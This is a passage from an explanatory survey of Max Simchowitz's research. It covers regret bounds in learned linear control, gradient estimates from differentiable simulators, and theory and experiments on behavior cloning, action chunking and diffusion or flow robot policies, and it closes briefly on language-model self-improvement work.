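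"Optimal" here refers only to the dependence on time and the two dimensions, in the worst case and for long enough runs, and not to the constants, which can be large. Both bounds also depend on $\lVert P\rVert$, a measure of the system's control cost even with full knowledge of the system. The upper bound grows like $\lVert P\rVert^{5.5}$ and the lower bound shrinks like $\lVert P\rVert^{-2}$, so at $\lVert P\rVert = 2$ they differ by a factor of about 180 from this dependence alone. Simchowitz and Foster left open whether closing the gap would take a better algorithm or only a better proof. The algorithm also needs an initial stabilizing controller, and finding one may be much of the problem for a new aircraft.

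The $\sqrt T$ rate still holds for fully unknown systems, but *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) widened the class of exceptions. Most earlier exceptions required the engineer to know part of the dynamics already. The paper instead requires that any error the learner cannot detect while using the best controller be harmless to performance. If actions are not penalized in the one-dimensional system, for example, the best controller is $K = -a/b$, and the undetectable errors scale $a$ and $b$ by the same factor, which leaves $K$ unchanged. The same system fails the condition if actions are penalized. When the condition holds, certainty equivalence with a short warm-up and no further exploration has expected regret of order $\log^2 T$. Going from 10,000 steps to a million multiplies $\sqrt T$ by 10 but $\log^2 T$ by only 2.25.

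All of this assumes random noise, but disturbances such as gusts of wind may not be random. In *Improper Learning for Non-Stochastic Control*, Simchowitz, Singh and Hazan (2020) let an opponent choose the disturbances and the costs, within limits, and gave the learner only partial sensor readings. Regret now compares the learner with the linear controller that would have done best on the disturbances that occurred. Their learner subtracts the effects of its own past actions from the sensor readings, which leaves the readings it would have seen had it done nothing. It bases each action on a weighted sum of recent corrected readings and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. Since its actions cannot influence the corrected readings, the cost is a convex function of the weights and has no poor local minima. If the system is unknown, the learner first estimates it by least squares. Regret grows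 like $\sqrt T$ for a known system and $T^{2/3}$ for an unknown one. When the disturbances also contain some randomness and the costs curve upward everywhere, these rates improve to a power of $\log T$ and to $\sqrt T$, respectively. Simchowitz improved on these results later that year in *Making Non-Stochastic Control (Almost) as Easy as Stochastic* (2020).

### Gradients through a simulator

Robots that touch things have highly nonlinear dynamics, and engineers often train their controllers in simulation instead. The usual method adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the expected cost, which requires an estimate of that cost's slope, or gradient. One way to estimate it is to run the simulator many times with random noise added to the actions and see which perturbations went with lower costs. A *differentiable simulator* can also compute the exact derivative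 of each run's cost, and averaging these derivatives gives another estimate. This seems like an improvement because it uses more information from each run.

Suh and colleagues showed that it can fail badly. In a one-step problem with cost $f(\theta + w)$ and Gaussian noise $w$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, the two estimates from $N$ samples are

$$g_0 = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f(\theta+w_i)\,\frac{w_i}{\sigma^2}, \qquad g_1 = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f'(\theta+w_i).$$

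The estimate $g_0$ uses only sampled costs, and $g_1$ uses derivatives. Let $f$ be a unit step, equal to 0 below zero and 1 from zero up, as when a ball either clears a wall or hits it. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise smooths the expected cost into an S-shaped curve whose slope at the step is $1/(0.1\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about 3.99. But the derivative of the step is 0 everywhere except at the jump, which a random sample has zero probability of hitting, so $g_1$ is 0 however many samples the engineer takes. The estimate $g_0$ is noisy but correct on average, and with 1,000 samples it is typically off by about 0.2.

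Many simulators replace jumps with steep ramps, which makes the derivative estimate correct on average but not much more useful. If the step becomes a ramp 0.001 wide with a slope of 1,000, only about 0.4% of samples land on it. In a batch of 100, the chance that every sample misses is roughly two in three, and the estimate is then exactly 0. If one sample hits, the estimate is 10. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*. It is hard to notice because the derivatives in most batches are identical and so look reliable.

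Stiff contact causes a different problem. A simulator may model two touching blocks as if a spring pushed them apart. A stiffer spring is more realistic but gives larger derivatives, so the derivative estimate varies more from batch to batch. Chaotic motion has a similar effect. In a double pendulum, small sensitivities multiply over time, and on long runs the derivative estimate becomes noisier than the sampled-cost one.

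The paper's remedy is to mix the two estimates:

$$g_\alpha = \alpha g_1 + (1-\alpha) g_0, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Earlier methods chose the weight $\alpha$ to make the variance as small as possible. On the unit step that is the worst choice, because $g_1$ has zero variance and would get all the weight. Suh and colleagues therefore add a limit. If $\varepsilon$ is a margin of error for $g_0$ and $\gamma$ is the largest error the user will accept, then $\alpha$ must satisfy

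$$\varepsilon + \alpha\lVert g_1 - g_0\rVert \le \gamma.$$

For the unit step with $g_0 = 3.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the weight on the derivatives can be at most about 0.125, which gives a mixed estimate of 3.49. If there are too few samples to get $\varepsilon$ below $\gamma$, the method uses sampled costs alone.

They compared the three estimates on simulated tasks. The pushing and tennis runs lasted 200 steps each.

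| Task | Derivatives only | Sampled costs only | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push a block, soft contact (spring constant 10) | Better | Worse | Matches derivatives |
| Push a block, stiff contact (spring constant 1,000) | Worse | Better | Favors the better estimate |
| Move an object by friction | Fast start, then soon gets worse | Succeeds | Succeeds slightly faster |
| Bounce balls to a target with a paddle (21 policy parameters) | Misses many balls | Succeeds | Succeeds slightly faster |

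These are small problems, and the mixture's advantage over sampled costs was modest on the last two. Derivatives also take more computing time per run, so comparing methods at an equal number of samples favors derivatives. The experiments did not include simulators that solve an optimization problem at each time step, which are less affected by stiffness but can still have jumps caused by the shapes of objects.

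The question still matters in practice, since *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists several current simulators that provide derivatives on graphics processors, including Brax, a version of MuJoCo, and NVIDIA's Warp and Newton. Later work has supported the 2022 diagnosis more than the remedy. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) reran the experiments and confirmed that methods based only on variance are unreliable when there are jumps. But they had to set $\gamma$ separately for each task, at values from 0.005 to 100 million. This range makes the right value hard to guess, although some variation is expected because $\gamma$ is in the units of each task's gradient. With only 10 samples on a task with a ball and a wall, the mixture did not use the derivatives at all. A simpler test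 for jumps, with the same setting for every task, did as well or better.

Onoda and colleagues also tried three standard benchmarks: a pole balanced on a cart, a hopping robot and a four-legged robot. They made contact 50 times stiffer than usual for the hopper and 10 times stiffer for the four-legged robot. Even so, the 2022 method did no better than choosing $\alpha$ by variance alone, and on both robots, choosing it by variance separately at every time step worked best. On these tasks, noisy derivatives seem to be a bigger problem than biased ones.

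## Teaching robots from demonstrations

The controllers in the last section learned from a cost that an engineer had written down. Nobody has a good formula for the cost of a badly folded shirt, but a person can fold one by guiding a robot's arms while a computer records. *Behavior cloning* turns such recordings into a policy. From an expert's states $x_t$ and actions $u_t$, it chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ with the smallest

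$$\sum_t \lVert \hat\pi(x_t) - u_t \rVert^2.$$

This sum covers only the states that the expert visited. When the robot acts on its own, each mistake takes it to a slightly different state, where the recordings are less useful and the next mistake may be larger. This is called *compounding error*. An error of 0.001 that grows by 20% a step reaches about 1.5 after 40 steps. If errors instead shrank by 20% a step, the total would never exceed 0.005, even with a new error of 0.001 at every step. The *horizon*, the number of steps over which the policy acts, therefore matters a great deal when errors grow but hardly at all when they shrink.

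An older remedy, DAgger, has the expert label the states the robot reaches and then retrains the robot on them, so the expert is needed throughout training. In his papers, Simchowitz mostly studies how well robots can learn from demonstrations recorded in advance.

### Stabilizing controllers and added noise

People often do the same task in different ways. If half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy trained to minimize squared error may average them and steer the robot into the obstacle. A *generative control policy* produces its actions with a generative model. A diffusion model, for example, starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible action remains, so the robot can go left on some runs and right on others.

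Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, gave conditions under which this works even for experts who vary as much as that. Their policy outputs a sequence of small controllers rather than raw actions. Each has the form

$$u = \bar u + \bar K(x - \bar x),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar u$ are a target state and action, and $\bar K$ sets how strongly to correct a deviation. Suppose deviations in a one-dimensional system grow by 20% a step when nothing corrects them, and actions add directly to the state. A controller with $\bar K = -0.7$ halves them at each step instead.

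The theory assumes that every demonstration comes with such controllers. An engineer can compute them in a simulator with known, smooth dynamics. Many robot arms already have an equivalent, because they accept target positions and correct their own motion toward them.

Block and colleagues also follow the common practice of adding a little random noise to the recorded states during training while leaving the expert's actions alone. Their new step is to add the same noise to the policy's observations when the robot runs. This makes the odds of going left or right change gradually with the robot's position, and the controllers keep the robot on whichever path it takes.

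Over $H$ sequences of controllers, the probability that imitator and expert differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at a given time is at most a constant times

$$H\varepsilon + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{h=1}^{H} W_h,$$

where $W_h$ is the average distance between the expert's distribution of controllers and the model's. Nothing here grows exponentially with the horizon. The bound improves slowly, though. With the best choice of $\varepsilon$, it shrinks like the cube root of the model's error, so a model 1,000 times as accurate earns a bound only 10 times as good.

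In a simulation of a two-dimensional quadrotor, a policy trained on one demonstration with controllers and plenty of noise outperformed a policy trained on ten demonstrations with neither, although its results varied a lot between training runs.

### Why copying well can fail

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied imitation learning without this extra machinery. Earlier theory showed that when actions come from a finite list, such as words or chess moves, compounding error grows at most polynomially with the horizon, and the right training loss sometimes removes the growth altogether. But those proofs rely on the learner often choosing exactly the expert's action. With continuous actions, a learner can estimate a curve to within about $1/n$ from $n$ examples and still almost never match its exact value.

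The 2025 paper makes the physical system as forgiving as possible. A system is *exponentially stable* if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two starting states and any two sequences of actions,

$$\lVert x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1} \rVert \le C\rho^t \lVert x_1 - x'_1 \rVert + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k} \lVert u_k - u'_k \rVert.$$

The effect of any push must shrink by a constant factor per step, both when nobody is steering (open loop) and when the expert is (closed loop).

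The proof rests on two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. With the constants from the paper's simulation, rounded, and a state made up of two numbers $p$ and $q$, they are

$$\text{System 1:}\quad p' = 1.125p + 0.188q + u_p, \qquad q' = -0.188p + 0.75q + u_q,$$

$$\text{System 2:}\quad p' = -0.969p + 0.188q + u_p, \qquad q' = 0.75q + u_q.$$

Both systems are stable without control input. In the demonstrations, $p$ starts at 0 and the expert applies $u_p = -0.188q$ and $u_q = 0$. This keeps $p$ at 0 while $q$ shrinks by 25% each step, so the recordings from the two systems are identical.

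A learner that copies this must still decide how to react if $p$ drifts away from 0. If it adds $a\,p$ to $u_p$, each step multiplies the drift by $1.125 + a$ in system 1 and by $-0.969 + a$ in system 2. System 1 is stable only if $a$ is below $-0.125$, and system 2 only if $a$ is above $-0.031$, so no value of $a$ stabilizes both. With the best compromise, the drift grows by about 4.7% a step in either system, or roughly 98-fold over 100 steps.

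In system 1, $p$ tends to grow but its link with $q$ pulls it back, so doing nothing would have been safe. Copying the expert cancels that link.

To cause the first drift, Simchowitz and colleagues start half of the demonstrations in another region, where the expert's action follows a curved function that the learner cannot recover exactly. The expert moves from there straight to the origin, but the learner misses it slightly in the $p$ direction, in which it has never seen a correction.

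### The lower bounds and ways around them

Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's own states after $n$ demonstrations. For any algorithm that returns a "simple" policy, some problem in the family gives an expected extra cost of at least

$$C_2 \min\left\{1.05^H \varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $L$ limits how steeply the policy can react to the state and $M$ limits how sharply that reaction can bend. Halving $\varepsilon_n$ by collecting more data holds this bound down for only about 14 more steps.

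A simple policy depends only on the current state, varies smoothly with it, and has the same random noise, if any, in every state. An ordinary smooth neural network trained by regression is one example. The bound applies to any training method that cannot experiment further on the system, including offline reinforcement learning and methods that infer the expert's goals. It depends on the learner not knowing the system's dynamics, since otherwise the learner could restrict itself to policies that stabilize the system.

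A one-dimensional example in the paper shows why each restriction matters. Let $x_{t+1} = \pm 1.2\,x_t + u_t$, where the sign is fixed but unknown to the learner and 1.2 is an illustrative value. No smooth deterministic rule works for both signs, but a policy that alternates between $u = 1.2x$ and $u = -1.2x$ cancels the error within two steps. A policy that tosses a coin to choose between them at each step also usually succeeds quickly, but ten wrong guesses in a row, which have a probability of about 1 in 1,000, turn an error of 0.001 into 6.3. A third policy switches between the two rules according to the size of $x$, which makes it very jagged near zero.

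For a broader class of smooth random policies, the authors proved the weaker result that either the error compounds exponentially or it falls more slowly with extra data than the error on the expert's states. This result uses a measure of cost that gives more weight to rare, large failures.

If the system can be unstable without control, the bound becomes $C_2\min\{2^H\varepsilon_n, 1\}$, and no policy can do better, even if it is non-smooth, random or dependent on the past. The proof needs a state with enough dimensions, about 36 for a horizon of 40.

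Demonstrations that never stray from a single path may be poor training data. Plain behavior cloning with a smooth policy does better when the expert's states are spread smoothly over a region and the expert can stabilize the system. Its error then grows only in proportion to the horizon, once its error on the expert's states is small enough.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a four-dimensional version of the stable construction, using 8,192 demonstrations and testing runs of up to 32 steps. Plain cloning got worse at the task during training even as its error on held-out expert data fell. Diffusion Policy, a popular robot-learning method, drifted less. It did better still, and the exponential growth disappeared, when it used *action chunking*, which means predicting several actions at once and executing them before observing again.

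Purely random actions beat every learned policy on longer runs. They caused larger errors at first, but the system's stability kept those errors from building up. The authors designed the test to be hard, and it measured drift in a single direction, so it is weak evidence of how often these failures occur on real robots.

### When action chunking helps

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved the chunking result in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. In an invented example, the system $x_{t+1} = 0.8x_t + u_t$ is stable by itself, but an imitator overreacts with $u_t = -1.9x_t$. If the imitator observes the state at every step, the state is multiplied by $-1.1$ each time and grows 45-fold in 40 steps. If it instead commits to four actions at once, and its faulty internal model predicts that the first will bring the state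 to 0, it sets the other three to 0. The state then goes from $x$ to $-1.1x$ and shrinks by 20% in each of the next three steps, so each chunk reduces it to 56% of its size at the start of the chunk. After 40 steps, it is 0.3% of its initial size.

In general, if the system is exponentially stable in open loop and the chunks are long enough, the total squared error over a run is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's data, however long the run is. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants. The bound also requires the imitator's policy to be stable on its own internal model, though that model need not be accurate. Zhang and colleagues leave open how best to ensure this stability.

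To benefit from predicting a long chunk of actions, a robot has to execute more than the first action before predicting again. On a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks raised success rates sharply, while the number of actions predicted mattered less. This worked because the arm was given target positions and its built-in controller kept it stable, much like the controllers in the 2023 guarantee. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

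For such systems, Zhang and colleagues instead change the demonstrations by adding random noise to the expert's actions as the robot executes them, while recording the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the system furthest in the directions where errors would grow fastest, so the recordings include corrections where they are most useful. Training on an even mix of noisy and clean runs gives an error bound that grows in proportion to the horizon rather than exponentially. This is consistent with the result for unstable systems, which assumes unaltered demonstrations.

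In the tests, noise injection did about as well as DAgger without further input from the expert. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones made results far worse. The paper acknowledges that shaking a robot during delicate work may be impractical.

### What makes generative policies work

The usual argument for generative control policies still relies on the example of an obstacle that a robot can pass on either side. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it imperative to represent several modes, or distinct ways of acting. The 2025 lower bounds suggested another benefit, since diffusion helped in that setting even though the expert had only one way of acting.

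*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared regression with flow models on 28 benchmarks. Flow models turn noise into an action by following a learned velocity, in this case over nine steps. Both methods used the same neural networks, which earlier comparisons had not ensured, according to the paper. The two performed about equally on most tasks. Flow was clearly better on only a few that required high precision, such as hanging a tool, and the choice of network affected performance more than the choice between flow and regression.

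Multiple modes in the data did not fully explain the remaining gap. When Pan and colleagues replaced a sampled action with the average of 64 samples, success at hanging the tool fell only from 80% to 76%. Averaging would have done much more damage if the samples had been split between distinct actions, such as turning left and turning right. They also recorded new demonstrations from a policy with no randomness, and flow still succeeded more often, by 72% to 64%, compared with 78% to 58% on the original human data. They call this narrowing slight, but the gap shrank by more than half, so hidden variety in the human data may matter more on this task than they allow.

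They then split a flow policy into three components, each a candidate explanation for its success: fitting a whole distribution of actions, adding noise during training, and computing the action in several steps with a training target for each. Their "minimal iterative policy" keeps only the last two. From an observation $o$, it computes

$$\hat a_0 = \pi(o, 0, 0), \qquad \hat a = \pi(o,\ 0.9\,\hat a_0,\ 0.9).$$

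The first step predicts the action from the observation alone. The second refines that prediction. For the second step, the network is trained to recover the expert's action $a$ from $0.9a + 0.1z$, where $z$ is random noise. The last input indicates which step the network is on. There is no randomness when the robot runs.

This policy roughly matched flow across the benchmarks. Adding noise alone did no better than regression, and using two steps without noise did worse. The table gives success rates after fine-tuning a large pretrained robot model, measured on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with instructions in everyday language.

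| Method | Object | Goal | Spatial | LIBERO 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression (squared error) | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 78.0% |
| Flow | 97.4% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 81.6% |
| Two-step policy | 95.8% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 82.2% |

Fitting a distribution therefore seems to matter least. The advantage appears to come from how the policies act off the expert's path. All the methods had similar errors on held-out expert data, but after a disturbance, the flow and two-step policies chose actions closer to combinations of what the expert had done nearby. Pan and colleagues do not know why.

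This partly fits the 2025 theory, where low error on the expert's states was also a poor guide to performance. The theory helps explain why chunking matters, but it doesn't explain the two-step policy's advantage over regression. Under the theory, a random policy can avoid the lower bound by varying its randomness with the state, but the two-step policy has no randomness. If it is smooth and chooses one action at a time, it is a simple policy and the lower bound applies to it. Chunking could protect it, but would protect a regression policy with the same chunks equally well.

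Two papers from 2026 partly support the finding. The survey *Physical AI* cites similar average results for regression and diffusion on LIBERO and calls for task-by-task evidence. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, researchers trained diffusion policies to rotate a T-shaped block, using equal numbers of clockwise and counterclockwise demonstrations in every training batch. Each of the 10 policies still turned the block almost always in one direction, which varied between training runs. A diffusion policy can evidently succeed without learning both modes, though the researchers treat the collapse as a fault to fix.

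The older explanation still holds in some cases. *MARS Policy* (2026) reports that flow captures several valid paths in a two-dimensional navigation task, and *MOSS* (2026) describes the MARS method as switching between random and deterministic generation depending on the situation. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' account, in which a small set of demonstrations with camera images rarely contains two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation, whereas two-dimensional demonstrations often do. They leave large-scale pretraining on many tasks as an open question.

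### Sequence models and fine-tuning

*Diffusion Forcing* (2024), by Boyuan Chen, Simchowitz, Tedrake, Vincent Sitzmann and others, trains a diffusion model on sequences in which every step has its own noise level. An ordinary diffusion model gives every step the same level, while a next-step predictor treats the past as clean and the future as unknown. Separate levels let the model combine the two approaches, for example by producing a nearly settled next second and a vague plan for the following minute. The team used the method for video, planning and robot control. In 2025, several of them published a follow-up paper on video models that can use varying amounts of past footage.

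*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, by Allen Ren and others including Simchowitz, uses reinforcement learning to improve policies trained by behavior cloning. Behavior cloning doesn't let a policy learn from its own successes and failures. Reinforcement learning does, but it usually needs the probability of each action, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. The paper treats each noise-removal step as a small decision with a known probability, so a standard algorithm can adjust all the steps according to whether the robot succeeds. Pan and colleagues later explained their two-step policy in a similar way, saying that noise in training prepares the second step to cope with errors in the first. They did not test whether their findings apply to fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

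Simchowitz's language model papers also concern models that build on their own output. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (ICLR 2025), written with Audrey Huang and others, starts from the observation that models often judge answers better than they write them. It analyzes when a model can train on its own judgments to make good answers more likely on the first attempt. The e3 paper (2025), led by Amrith Setlur, uses the same difference in ability while the model is answering. It trains a model to try an approach, check it and try another, so that accuracy keeps improving when the model gets more time than it had in training. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) cites the e3 paper alongside work on robot exploration.
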